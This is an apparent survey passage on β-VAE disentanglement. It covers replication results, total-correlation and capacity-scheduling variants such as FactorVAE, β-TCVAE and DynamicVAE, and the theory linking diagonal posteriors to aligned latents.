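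Fil and colleagues suggest that β needs to be scaled for harder datasets because their reconstruction loss is larger relative to the KL term. This explanation implies a change in the wrong direction, since a larger reconstruction loss would call for a larger β to keep the same balance. A better explanation is that the model loses factors that change few pixels. The object at the end of the robot arm takes up little of the picture, so encoding its shape, size and colour may not improve the reconstruction enough to offset the KL they add, even at β = 1. Fil and colleagues also saw poor reconstructions on MPI3D, and concluded that a model has to reproduce the images well before it can separate their factors. On this view, disentanglement and reconstruction improve together over some range of β and conflict only beyond it.

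They measured image quality by FID (lower is better) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs of objects and animals, using 128 latents and two seeds.

| Dataset | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 4 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 197.8 | 171.1 | 221.1 | 266.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 132.1 | 163.5 | 204.6 | 252.9 |

The images get steadily worse on both datasets as β rises above 1. Below 1 the pattern is mixed. The best FID is at β = 1 for CIFAR-10 and at β = 0.1 for CIFAR-100. All these images are poor by the standards of the time, when a GAN about as old as β-VAE had an FID of 29.3 on CIFAR-10.

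Fil and colleagues also compared traversals from three dSprites models with almost perfect scores, including one set of traversals reprinted from the 2017 paper. They judged that generally only two of the five latents had learned a factor well, and that even those might be entangled.

### Which 2017 claims survive

Repeats of the 2017 experiments support the central comparison in a weaker form. On dSprites, with a suitable β above 1, β-VAE separates position and scale better than an ordinary VAE and can reach a near-perfect score on the 2017 metric for four factors. It beats the VAE by about 14 points in Kumar and colleagues' best case, and Fil and colleagues found a similar gap between their median scores at β = 4 and β = 1. Every repeat on dSprites has also found that a high score comes at the expense of reconstruction.

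Some independent evidence supports β-VAE's advantage over InfoGAN. Kim and Mnih trained a version of InfoGAN with a more stable training method on dSprites, using ten seeds per setting, and found its scores "disappointingly low". In its best run, only scale had a clean code. They caution that they did not tune the network design extensively.

Higgins and colleagues described β-VAE as very stable to train and said that it disentangles consistently, but the Oxford experiments contradict this. The spread between seeds at β = 4 was almost three times that at β = 1. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports the same problem with another measure, the DCI score. On dSprites, β-VAE's score ranged from 0.157 to 0.471 across seeds, while the ordinary VAE's varied little. A user without labels cannot use these scores to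 tell good runs from bad ones, and so cannot discard the worse half as the 2017 group did.

The MPI3D result contradicts the general advice to set β above 1, though it comes from three seeds on one rendering. The 2017 paper's strongest claim, that β-VAE did about as well as the true factor values, holds only for the four-factor score and fails when the test includes shape or requires the value of a factor. Only the original experiment supports the tie with the semi-supervised DC-IGN, since none of these replications retrained that model.

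## Methods that try to keep disentanglement without the cost

β multiplies the whole KL term, although only part of that term concerns whether the latents are independent of one another. In 2018 two groups separately proposed putting the extra weight on that part alone. Others kept the whole term but changed its weight or its target during training. Both approaches aim for the code of a β-VAE with the reconstructions of an ordinary VAE.

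### Splitting the KL term in three

Hoffman and Johnson had already split the average KL term into the mutual information between image and code and the mismatch between the aggregated posterior and the prior. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* splits the mismatch once more. Write $q(z_j)$ for the distribution of latent $j$ over the whole dataset, then multiply and divide $q(z)/p(z)$ by the product of these distributions:

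$$\ln\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}=\ln\frac{q(z)}{\prod_j q(z_j)}+\sum_j\ln\frac{q(z_j)}{p(z_j)}.$$

The last part becomes a sum over latents because the prior is itself a product of independent normals. Averaging over all codes and adding the mutual information gives

$$\mathbb E_x D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\|p(z)\big)=I(x;z)+\underbrace{D_{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)}_{\text{total correlation}}+\underbrace{\sum_j D_{KL}\big(q(z_j)\|p(z_j)\big)}_{\text{per-latent divergence}}.$$

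Total correlation is zero exactly when the latents are independent. The per-latent divergence measures how far each latent's individual distribution is from the standard normal. For example, two zero-mean, jointly Gaussian latents with variance 1 and correlation 0.8 each match the prior, so their per-latent divergence is zero, but their total correlation is $-\tfrac12\ln(1-0.64)\approx0.51$ nats. Two independent zero-mean Gaussian latents with variance 4 have zero total correlation and a per-latent divergence of about 0.81 nats each.

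β-VAE multiplies all three parts by β. The method in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, called β-TCVAE, multiplies only the total correlation and leaves the other two at weight 1. Kim and Mnih arrived at the same objective from the other direction. Their FactorVAE takes the ordinary ELBO and subtracts γ times the total correlation, so a FactorVAE with weight γ is a β-TCVAE with β = 1 + γ. Both objectives are still lower bounds on $\log p(x)$, because total correlation is never negative.

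### Why weight only the total correlation

A heavier penalty on the mutual information between image and code makes reconstructions worse, and Kim and Mnih argue that it may be neither necessary nor desirable for disentangling. They point to InfoGAN, which disentangles by increasing this information, though they note that InfoGAN measures it on generated images while a VAE measures it on real ones.

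A small calculation comparing two codes shows what the new weighting changes. The data have two independent factors, each uniformly distributed with variance 1, and the encoder has negligible noise. One code gives each factor its own latent, and the other rotates the two factors by 45 degrees.

| Code | Total correlation | Per-latent divergence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per factor | 0 | 0.353 | 0.353 |
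| Mixed at 45 degrees | 0.307 | 0.046 | 0.353 |

The mixed latents are dependent, because $z_1$ reaches its maximum only when both factors do, which forces $z_2$ to be 0. This dependence raises the β-VAE penalty, but each mixed latent is also closer to a bell curve, which lowers the penalty by exactly the same amount. β-VAE therefore penalizes the mixed and unmixed codes equally at every β. A β-TCVAE with β = 6 adds 5 × 0.307 ≈ 1.5 nats more to the loss for the mixed code.

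The advantage disappears if the factors reach the latents as normal variables, since a rotation of independent normals has no total correlation. A flexible encoder can turn uniform factors into normal variables before mixing them, and the per-latent divergence is lower when it does. In practice this transformation is incomplete. Kim and Mnih plotted the latents of trained FactorVAEs and found distributions quite different from the prior.

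In experiments, the total correlation matters most. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* reports no significant change after removing the information penalty, or after replacing the fixed prior with a flexible one, which has much the same effect as ignoring the per-latent divergence. Kim and Mnih got somewhat lower scores when they penalised the whole mismatch with the prior instead of the total correlation alone.

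The ablation is weaker evidence about the mutual information than it looks, because it compares weights of 0 and 1, while the claim against β-VAE concerns weights of 4 and above. The DeepMind group holds that β-VAE disentangles because it limits this information. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025), a follow-up that repeatedly splits the total correlation further, leaves the mutual information aside because its role in disentangling is "still controversial".

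### Estimating the total correlation

Computing the total correlation exactly during training takes too much computation. The aggregated posterior $q(z)$ is the average of the posteriors of all images, so evaluating it at a single point on dSprites means averaging 737,280 Gaussian densities. Kim and Mnih first tried averaging over a batch. With ten latents, even a batch of 10,000 images gave negative estimates, although the total correlation is a KL divergence and cannot be negative. Posteriors become narrow during training, so a code drawn for an image outside the batch lies in the far tails of every posterior in the batch, and the estimate of $q(z)$ is much too small.

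FactorVAE avoids computing densities. It draws one code for each image in a batch of 64, which gives samples from $q(z)$. From another batch it makes shuffled codes by permuting each latent separately across the images, so that a new code might combine the first latent of one image with the second latent of another. Shuffling destroys any dependence between latents but leaves each latent's own distribution intact. A second network, the discriminator, then learns to output the probability $D(z)$ that a code is unshuffled. For the best possible discriminator, $D/(1-D)$ equals the ratio of the two densities, which gives

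$$\text{total correlation}\approx\mathbb E_{q(z)}\left[\ln\frac{D(z)}{1-D(z)}\right].$$

If the discriminator gives every unshuffled code a probability of 0.6, the estimate is $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$ nats. If it gives them all 0.5, the estimate is zero. The VAE learns to lower this estimate while the discriminator learns to tell shuffled codes from unshuffled ones. Kim and Mnih found that the discriminator always underestimated the true total correlation, but the true value still fell during training, and it fell further with a larger γ.

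β-TCVAE does without a second network. For a code $z_i$ drawn for image $i$ in a batch of $M$ images from a dataset of $N$, it uses

$$\ln q(z_i)\approx\ln\left[\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}q(z_i|x_j)\right].$$

The batch always includes the image that produced the code, so the largest term is never missing. The estimate is too low on average, but the factor $1/NM$ doesn't depend on the network weights, so it doesn't affect the gradient. Training therefore behaves as if it used a plain batch average over codes drawn from that same batch. Kim and Mnih had also tried this and obtained a trade-off like that of β-VAE, while *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* reports a clear improvement. The two groups used different networks on dSprites, one convolutional and one fully connected, which may explain the disagreement.

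How strongly a given weight penalizes total correlation also depends on the estimator. Kim and Mnih got their best dSprites results with γ between 35 and 40, while β-TCVAE did best with β = 6, which is equivalent to γ = 5. A discriminator that underestimates the total correlation needs a larger weight to apply the same penalty.

DIP-VAE, from Kumar and colleagues, uses the covariance matrix of the codes in place of the total correlation. It keeps the ordinary ELBO and adds a penalty on squared covariances between different latents and on any departure of a latent's variance from 1. One version computes the covariance matrix from the posterior means, and the other from the sampled codes. The two matrices differ only in the variances, because an encoder with diagonal covariance adds independent noise to each latent. Covariance is easy to compute but detects only linear dependence. For example,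 if $z_1$ is a standard normal and $z_2 = z_1^2-1$, their covariance is zero although $z_1$ determines $z_2$.

### What the total correlation penalty gained

Kim and Mnih trained FactorVAE and β-VAE on dSprites with ten seeds per setting and compared them by the FactorVAE score. At a reconstruction error of about 45, FactorVAE with γ = 40 averaged about 0.82 and β-VAE with β = 4 about 0.73. Both recovered position and scale but were less successful with orientation and shape. On 3D Shapes, their best average scores were similar, but FactorVAE had a lower reconstruction error, 3515 (γ = 36) against 3570 for β-VAE (β = 24).

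The error gap on 3D Shapes is only 1.5%, but it understates the difference. The loss there is a cross-entropy against colour intensities between 0 and 1, which stays well above zero even for a perfect reconstruction. A comparison with an ordinary VAE is more informative. Kim and Mnih estimated the log-likelihood of the models with the best scores:

| Dataset | VAE | β-VAE | FactorVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
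| dSprites | −43.3 | −46.1 (β = 4) | −51.9 (γ = 35) |
| 3D Shapes | −3517 | −3534 (β = 32) | −3520 (γ = 6) |

On 3D Shapes, FactorVAE scores 3 nats below the VAE and β-VAE scores 17 below. On dSprites, FactorVAE scores 8.6 nats below the VAE and β-VAE scores 2.8 below. So a FactorVAE that matches β-VAE on reconstruction error can still be a worse model of the data, and it avoids most of β-VAE's loss on only one of the two datasets.

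*Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* compared the methods by the mutual information gap (MIG) on dSprites and 3D Faces. As β grew, β-TCVAE reached a higher MIG than β-VAE while keeping a better ELBO. The best single models were close, with a MIG of 0.53 for β-TCVAE and 0.50 for β-VAE. The gain was mainly that more β-TCVAE runs produced a good code, though about half could still score poorly. FactorVAE did worse than β-VAE on dSprites with the fully connected networks used here, so its advantage depends on the architecture. On 3D Chairs, β-TCVAE found two properties that β-VAE missed, the chair's material and the rotation of the legs on swivel chairs. The paper suggests that these subtle properties need more mutual information than β-VAE allows.

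Kim and Mnih caution that low total correlation is necessary but not sufficient for disentangling. If every latent collapses to the prior, the total correlation is zero, but the code contains no information. If all but one collapse, the total correlation is still zero, but the code is not disentangled. They therefore insist on comparing models at the same reconstruction error. Low total correlation is necessary only if the factors are independent in the data. If large objects mostly appear on the left, a code with one latent for size and one for position has a positive total correlation, so the penalty discourages it.

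### Raising the capacity during training

*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* keeps the KL term whole and sets its size directly. The objective is

$$\mathbb E_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)]-\gamma\,\big|D_{KL}(q(z|x)\|p(z))-C\big|,$$

where γ is unrelated to FactorVAE's weight. It is set to 1000, which is large enough to hold the KL close to the target $C$. On dSprites, $C$ rises in a straight line from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps. On CelebA it rises to 50.

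The method relies on the order in which factors improve the reconstruction. While $C$ is small, the code has room only for position. As $C$ grows, the next factor becomes worth encoding, ideally in an unused latent and without changing the latents already in use. Once $C$ is high, the rate can be high too, so the reconstructions should be sharp.

On a coloured version of dSprites, the DeepMind group found separate latents for vertical position, horizontal position, scale, shape and rotation, and three more for colour. They judged the reconstructions hard to distinguish by eye from the originals. On 3D Chairs they could not say what the right latents would be, but most traversals changed one or a few recognisable features. All of this evidence is visual, and the paper includes no disentanglement scores or table of reconstruction errors.

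The three-part split shows a problem with setting the target $C$ too high. The factors of the original dSprites account for at most 13.5 nats, so to reach a target of 25 nats the model must add at least 11.5 nats of total correlation and per-latent divergence, and the objective does not distinguish between the two. Because the penalty uses an absolute value, it penalizes a KL below the target as much as one the same distance above it. Too large a $C$ can therefore increase the dependence between latents that the method is meant to avoid.

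### Lowering β during training

*DynamicVAE* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2020) adjusts β itself to make the KL follow a rising target. At each training step, a controller of the type used in industrial machinery compares the recent KL with the target, raising β when the KL is too high and lowering it when the KL is too low. On dSprites, β starts at 150 and the target rises from 0.5 to 20 nats in increments of 0.15, each lasting 6,000 training steps, for a total of about 780,000. By the end, β has fallen below 1. The target rises slowly because a sudden rise in the KL can let several factors into the code at once, where they mix.

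Shao and colleagues measured a robust variant of the mutual information gap (MIG), averaged over five seeds. The table gives this score for each factor. ControlVAE is the group's earlier controller.

| Method | x | y | Shape | Scale | Orientation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynamicVAE | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.478 |
| FactorVAE (γ = 10) | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.476 |
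| ControlVAE | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.430 |
| Capacity-controlled β-VAE | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.405 |
| β-VAE (β = 4) | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.163 |
| VAE | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.045 |

DynamicVAE ties with FactorVAE on disentanglement, and its reconstruction error of about 11.8 is close to that of the ordinary VAE and much lower than FactorVAE's. The DynamicVAE paper concludes that the method removes the trade-off. It also reports that late in training, after the factors have separated, the reconstruction error keeps falling while the disentanglement score stays level.

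The most informative comparison is between the top and bottom rows. DynamicVAE finishes training with β below 1 and the VAE has β = 1 throughout, so they end with nearly the same objective, yet DynamicVAE scores ten times higher. The difference must come from how β changed during training. Starting with a large β seems to separate the factors into different latents, and lowering it afterwards makes each latent more precise without changing which factor it encodes.

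The claim that DynamicVAE disentangles all five dSprites factors is based on traversals, but the model's gaps for orientation and shape are small. Some of the shortfall on orientation is unavoidable because squares and ovals are symmetric. The comparison with FactorVAE is also limited, because that baseline used γ = 10, well below the 35 to 40 that worked best for Kim and Mnih.

*L-VAE* retrained DynamicVAE in an outside test and got less favourable results. On dSprites, DynamicVAE's error was 31.6, compared with 12.5 for a VAE and 25.0 for β-VAE with β = 2, and its MIG was about the same as β-VAE's (0.31 against 0.30). On Isaac3D, rendered images of a robot arm in a kitchen, DynamicVAE had twice the error of β-VAE and lower scores on all six disentanglement measures. Training time may explain some of this. *L-VAE* trained for at most 300,000 steps, and on the original schedule the target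 would have reached only 8 nats by then, enough for position and scale but not for shape or rotation. If so, the method works but is slow and sensitive to its settings, and a user without labels would find it hard to notice that training had stopped too early.

### Learning the weight

*L-VAE* (the name stands for "learnable VAE") trains the weights of the two terms along with the networks. With $L_R$ for the reconstruction loss, its loss is

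$$\frac{1}{\sigma_0^2}L_R+\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2}D_{KL}+\sigma_0^2+\sigma_1^2,$$

and the ratio $\sigma_0^2/\sigma_1^2$ plays the part of β. The last two terms stop the weights from shrinking to nothing.

For given losses, the best $\sigma_0^2$ is $\sqrt{L_R}$ and the best $\sigma_1^2$ is $\sqrt{D_{KL}}$, so the learned β tends towards $\sqrt{L_R/D_{KL}}$. This value depends only on the sizes of the two losses, so rescaling the pixels changes it, and it matches a β that disentangles well only by chance.

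The results fit this interpretation. As a check, *L-VAE* also trained a plain β-VAE with β fixed at the value the first model had learned.

| Dataset | Learned β | MIG, learned weights | MIG, fixed β | Error, learned weights | Error, fixed β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 1.39 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 21.1 | 18.1 |
| MPI3D | 1.05 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 10.8 | 10.6 |
| Falcor3D | 2.34 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 98.0 | 98.4 |
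| Isaac3D | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 13.0 | 12.4 |

Falcor3D consists of renderings of a living room under different lighting and camera positions. Learning the weights raised the MIG on two datasets, lowered it on one and made no real difference on the other. The method also still needs labels, because *L-VAE* used the 2017 score on a validation set to choose the batch size and number of training steps.

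*L-VAE* adds to the evidence that disentanglement does not require β above 1. Across many training settings on MPI3D and Isaac3D, models with a smaller β tended to have lower reconstruction error and a higher score on the 2017 paper's disentanglement metric. This agrees with what Fil and colleagues found on MPI3D. The evidence is weaker for Isaac3D, where the tuned β-VAE with β = 2 beat the ordinary VAE on five of the six disentanglement measures.

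On Falcor3D, β-VAE with β = 4 had about half the reconstruction error of the VAE (105 against 215). With ideal training this could not happen, because the best model at a larger β never reconstructs better than the best model at a smaller β. So a measured trade-off, or the lack of one, partly reflects how well each run trained.

### Combining the penalties

Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, join the capacity target and the total correlation penalty in one loss, which they call bfVAE:

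$$L_R+\beta\,\big|D_{KL}-C\big|+\gamma\cdot\text{total correlation}.$$

A combined objective can weight the KL term by β, give it a target $C$, and add a total correlation penalty weighted by γ. It reduces to β-VAE when γ = 0 and $C$ = 0, and to FactorVAE when β = 1 and $C$ = 0. The target controls how much information the latent code can hold, and the total correlation penalty discourages statistical dependence between the latents.

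Most of the bfVAE tests use tables of numbers instead of images. On synthetic data with 100 columns and six known factors, bfVAE and FactorVAE both scored 1.00 on the 2017 score and the FactorVAE score, but bfVAE's reconstruction error was less than a third of FactorVAE's (0.39 against 1.28). The ordinary VAE also scored 0.99 on both, so this dataset was too easy to tell the methods apart on disentanglement. β-VAE scored 0.64 on the 2017 score, and its reconstruction error was 0.56, lower than the VAE's 1.35. With ideal training, β-VAE can have a lower error than the VAE only if β is below 1.

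The image results are mixed:

| Dataset | bfVAE | FactorVAE | β-VAE | VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, error | 3.10 | 3.46 | 5.11 | 3.28 |
| MNIST, separation index | 0.184 | 0.089 | 0.053 | 0.078 |
| CelebA, error | 11.07 | 10.36 | 19.58 | 10.16 |
| CelebA, separation index | 0.116 | 0.052 | 0 | 0.029 |

Lang and colleagues devised the separation index, a score for data without known factors. It measures how little the latents overlap in the pixels or columns they affect. It cannot show whether a latent matches a real factor, and they describe it as a non-causal stand-in for scores that can. On CelebA, bfVAE reconstructs better than β-VAE but slightly worse than the VAE. β-VAE is a weak baseline there because it kept only one active latent, which suggests that β was too large. A loss with three settings to tune will also tend to beat its own special cases if those settings are chosen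 well.

### Restoring detail with a second model

Another way to avoid the trade-off is to let β-VAE produce a blurry image and use another model to add the detail. *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion autoencoder, which encodes an image into a code and reconstructs the image by removing noise step by step, guided by that code. It produces much better images than a VAE, but nothing in its training separates the factors.

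Jin and colleagues first train a diffusion autoencoder and a β-VAE separately on the same kind of images, then add a loss that pulls the diffusion model's code towards the β-VAE's code. They also use the diffusion model to set the β-VAE's capacity target $C$. As the diffusion model removes noise, the entropy of its intermediate image falls. They set $C$ using the ratio of the final image's entropy to the current one's, instead of following a hand-chosen linear schedule.

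The second model can make sharp pictures even if the disentangled code contains no more information. If it receives only the code, it has to invent the missing detail and may produce a convincing image of a slightly different face. If it also receives other information about the image, the reconstruction can be faithful, but that information may include factors that have not been disentangled. The bound $D\ge H-R$ still applies to all the information that passes from the image to the decoder.

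### A law or a product of the objective?

On a dataset like dSprites, a model can encode each factor precisely in its own latent and still reconstruct images well. In the DeepMind group's capacity experiment, the model encoded each true factor in its own latent, and its reconstructions at 23.8 nats were still of high quality.

A code with less information, or a lower rate, must reconstruct worse. β-VAE loses reconstruction quality because its fixed, large β lowers the rate while separating the factors. FactorVAE weakens that link by penalising dependence between latents and mostly leaving the rate alone, while DynamicVAE does so by lowering the rate early in training and raising it later. DynamicVAE achieved a high disentanglement score with reconstruction error close to a standard VAE's. This is the strongest evidence that the trade-off between disentanglement and reconstruction comes from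 the objective, although it rests on one group's experiments on dSprites.

Each of the later methods still depends on a setting, such as γ, the final capacity or the length of the schedule, whose value can be confirmed only with labels. Discrete factors also remain a problem under a Gaussian prior. Kim and Mnih found that neither β-VAE nor FactorVAE could reliably capture shape on dSprites, and they suggest that this would need discrete latents.

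The conflict between disentanglement and reconstruction is harder to avoid for photographs. A photograph of a face contains far more detail than a few dozen nameable factors can describe. Any code that reproduces it exactly must also record the position of each strand of hair, and the 2017 definition of disentanglement gives no rule for dividing that information among the latents.

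## Why the latents line up with single factors

Every method so far relies on latents tending to line up with single factors, which the β-VAE objective does not explicitly require. A latent can encode horizontal position or a mixture of position and size, and the decoder can work with either. If the factors are normally distributed, the mixed code from the first section fits the prior as well as the unmixed one. Yet trained β-VAEs often learn the unmixed code, and the 2017 argument about limited capacity does not explain why.

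### The prior has no preferred axes

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, state the puzzle as two propositions. Take any trained model, rotate all its codes by a matrix $U$, and let the decoder undo the rotation before it draws. The probability of an image is then

$$\int p(z)\,p(x|U^\top z)\,dz=\int p(Uz)\,p(x|z)\,dz=\int p(z)\,p(x|z)\,dz.$$

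Rotating the latent codes before decoding them leaves the likelihood unchanged for every rotation, because the density of a standard normal depends only on a code's distance from the origin, not on its direction.

The second proposition extends this to the ELBO. The reconstruction term stays the same because the decoder undoes the rotation, and the KL term stays the same because the posterior rotates while the prior is rotationally symmetric. The rotation therefore leaves the objective unchanged for any β. Rolínek and colleagues give the example of a code for faces whose latents represent azimuth, skin brightness and hair length. After one such rotation, the first latent is 0.75 times the azimuth plus 0.25 times the brightness plus 0.61 times the hair length. Reconstruction is as good as before, but the individual latents are no longer interpretable.

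The result for the ELBO assumes that the encoder can output the rotated posterior, but a standard encoder usually cannot, because it is restricted to a diagonal covariance. Suppose an image's posterior has variance 0.04 in one latent and 1 in the other. Rotated by 45 degrees, it has variance 0.52 in both latents and a covariance of 0.48 between them, which the encoder cannot represent. If both variances were 0.04, the rotated posterior would still be diagonal and the encoder could output it. The restriction therefore favors certain axes only among latents that the encoder stores with different precision. Designers chose the diagonal form for convenience, which is why "Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)" describes the effect as accidental.

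### What the encoder's noise costs

The rest of the argument concerns how the encoder's noise affects the decoded image. The decoder's Jacobian $J$ at a given code is a table of slopes, with one row per pixel and one column per latent. Column $c_j$ lists how fast each pixel changes as latent $j$ changes, and its length $\|c_j\|$ is how fast the image as a whole changes.

Rolínek and colleagues assume that, after training, each latent is either active, with a posterior variance far below 1, or passive, with a posterior that has collapsed to the prior. For an active latent, $\sigma_j^2$ is negligible beside $-\ln\sigma_j^2$, so its KL is roughly $\tfrac12(\mu_j^2-\ln\sigma_j^2-1)$. In the β-VAEs they trained, this approximation stayed within 3% of the true KL for at least the last 90% of training.

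Now hold fixed what the decoder draws from the posterior means, and look only at the extra error that the noise adds. Small noise $\epsilon$ moves the image by $J\epsilon$. The noise in different latents is independent, so the expected squared movement is $\sum_j\|c_j\|^2\sigma_j^2$. With a Gaussian decoder of variance 1, the noise contributes this much to the loss:

$$\tfrac12\sum_j\|c_j\|^2\sigma_j^2-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\sum_j\ln\sigma_j^2.$$

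Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sigma_j^2=\beta/\|c_j\|^2$, so a latent that moves the image a lot gets little noise. Substituting this back leaves a constant plus

$$\tfrac{\beta}{2}\ln\prod_j\|c_j\|^2.$$

(Rolínek and colleagues fix the total KL instead of weighting it by β, and arrive at the same product.)

The loss therefore depends on the product of the lengths of the columns of $J$, and rotating the latents changes that product. By Hadamard's inequality, the product is at least the volume of the slanted box that the columns span. If we build the box one column at a time, each new column multiplies the volume by its height above the span of the earlier columns. This height is at most the column's length, and equals it only if the column is orthogonal to all the earlier ones. Rotating the latent axes doesn't change the volume, $\sqrt{\det(J^\top J)}$, or $\sum_j\mu_j^2$. So the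 rotations with the lowest loss are those that make the columns orthogonal.

Take two factors that change the image in perpendicular directions, one by 4 units per unit of latent and the other by 1. If each factor has its own latent, the product of squared lengths is 16 × 1 = 16. After a rotation by 45 degrees, each column has a squared length of (16 + 1)/2 = 8.5, and the product is 72.25. The mixed code costs

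$$\beta\cdot\tfrac12\ln\frac{72.25}{16}\approx0.75\,\beta$$

nats more per image, or 3 nats at β = 4. Only the ratio of the two lengths matters here, provided that both latents are active.

### When two factors matter equally

If both factors move the image by 4 units, the aligned product is 16 × 16 = 256. Rotation leaves each squared length at (16 + 16)/2 = 16, so the product is still 256 and the noise does not favor one set of axes over another.

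Rolínek and colleagues tested this by training a linear β-VAE on points from a rectangle embedded linearly in three dimensions. The ratio below compares the rectangle's two sides. Their disentanglement score is a variant of the MIG that also handles continuous factors. The penalty for mixing follows from the formula above.

| Ratio of the two factors | Cost of a 45-degree mixture | Disentanglement score |
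|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.51 ± 0.28 |
| 1.2 | 0.017 β | 0.76 ± 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.080 β | 0.98 ± 0.06 |

With equal sides, four restarts gave four arbitrary rotations. A side ratio of 1.5 was enough to fix the axes almost every time, even though the penalty for mixing the factors is tiny.

Horizontal and vertical position in dSprites are close to the tied case. Averaged over all shapes and orientations, moving an object sideways changes as many pixels as moving it up, and in the capacity experiment of *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* the two positions always received equal KL. By this argument, β-VAE should have trouble separating them. Consistent with this, the ordinary β-VAE in the DynamicVAE comparison isolated scale much better than either position, although position matters more to the reconstruction. But Higgins and colleagues found a separate latent for each position, so something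 often breaks the tie.

One possible tie-breaker is the distribution of positions, which is uniform over a square while the prior is Gaussian. If the code matches the prior, a step in a latent moves the object far in the middle of the image and only slightly near an edge. For an object near the left edge and halfway up, the two columns of the decoder's Jacobian therefore have very different lengths. Mixing the columns equally at a code $(z_1,z_2)$ raises the loss by $\beta\ln\cosh\big((z_1^2-z_2^2)/2\big)$, which averages about 0.31β nats over the prior. This calculation assumes an idealised decoder and a code that fits the prior exactly, so it shows that a tie-breaker exists but not that it decides the outcome on dSprites.

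### Removing the diagonal restriction

According to the theory, a β-VAE should lose its alignment if its encoder can output any covariance matrix. Rolínek and colleagues trained such a model as a control. They measured how far the decoder's columns are from orthogonal, where 0 means perfectly orthogonal, and used the value for a random decoder as a reference.

| Measure | β-VAE | VAE | β-VAE, full covariance | Plain autoencoder | Random decoder |
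|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, disentanglement score | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.09 | – |
| dSprites, distance from orthogonal | 0.76 | 1.08 | 1.73 | 1.62 | 1.86 |
| MNIST, distance from orthogonal | – | 1.59 | 1.93 | 1.83 | 2.11 |
| Fashion-MNIST, distance from orthogonal | – | 1.36 | 2.02 | 1.87 | 2.11 |

A β-VAE whose encoder has a full covariance aligns its latents with single factors no better than a plain autoencoder, which has no noise. On dSprites, the full-covariance and diagonal-covariance β-VAEs both used β = 4, so the KL weight alone does not produce the alignment. Across restarts of the β-VAE, runs in which the columns of the decoder's Jacobian were closer to orthogonal also had higher disentanglement scores.

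However, the effect is far from complete. The score of 0.33 on dSprites is low, with a standard deviation of 0.15 across runs, and on MNIST the ordinary VAE is closer to a random decoder than to an orthogonal one. The theorem is also limited, because it treats the noise error separately from the rest of the loss and describes the decoder only in a small neighbourhood of each code.

A further gap is that orthogonal columns alone do not determine which orthogonal directions the latents follow, as Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) point out in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*. For linear networks and a simplified loss, they prove that the directions are the principal components of the data, which agrees with the linear Gaussian example. For nonlinear networks, they offer only the intuition that the latents follow local principal components, which can differ between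 regions of the data.

### Other accounts of the alignment

The DeepMind group suspected a year before the proof that the diagonal posterior lines the latents up with single factors. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* treats each latent as a noisy channel and argues in two steps. First, a large β makes the posteriors of different images overlap, which harms reconstruction least if images with nearby codes look alike, so it favours a smooth code. The group trained two models on images of a blurred spot at different positions. The VAE with β = 1 spread the position over four latents, and the picture changed in sudden jumps. The model with β = 150 used two latents and moved the spot smoothly.

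Second, factors contribute different amounts to the reconstruction, so they should be encoded with different precisions, and a diagonal posterior can give different precisions only to different latents. Rolínek and colleagues present their theorem as confirmation of this step. The spot images don't illustrate it well, though, because the two position coordinates of a round spot contribute equally.

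Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, dropped the assumption that latents are either active or passive. They approximate the decoder's log-probability by a quadratic around the posterior mean, which is accurate when the posterior is narrow. For a Gaussian decoder with variance 1, the best posterior covariance is then

$$\Sigma^{-1}=I+\tfrac1\beta J^\top J.$$

If $\Sigma$ must be diagonal, training pushes $J^\top J$ towards a diagonal matrix, and a diagonal $J^\top J$ is the same thing as orthogonal columns. With the noise removed from the formula, β-VAE becomes an ordinary autoencoder with two penalties, one on the size of the codes and one on the Jacobian. In the diagonal case, the second penalty is at most

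$$\tfrac\beta2\sum_j\ln\!\Big(1+\tfrac1\beta\|c_j\|^2\Big).$$

The extra 1 in the formula matters at large β. For a fixed decoder with directions of length 4 and 1, the formula gives a 45-degree mixture a penalty of 0.49 nats at β = 1, about 0.93 nats near β = 6, and 0.79 nats at β = 16. A larger β favors aligned axes more strongly until noise begins to obscure the weaker direction. This fits the rise and fall of the 2017 score as β grows, although other explanations fit it too.

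Kumar and Poole checked the link between covariance and Jacobian on MNIST. They allowed covariances only within small blocks of two or three latents, and in many cases $J^\top J$ developed the same block pattern. They also trained small VAEs on two-dimensional data from a known model, whose two latents had effects of different strength. With a diagonal covariance, the runs with the best ELBO all learned the same axes. This suggests that the solution is unique, but Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022) object in *Embrace the Gap* that a unique solution need not be the true one. In the two-dimensional data, the columns of the true mixing matrix were random and not orthogonal, so there is no reason to expect the learned axes to match the true latents.

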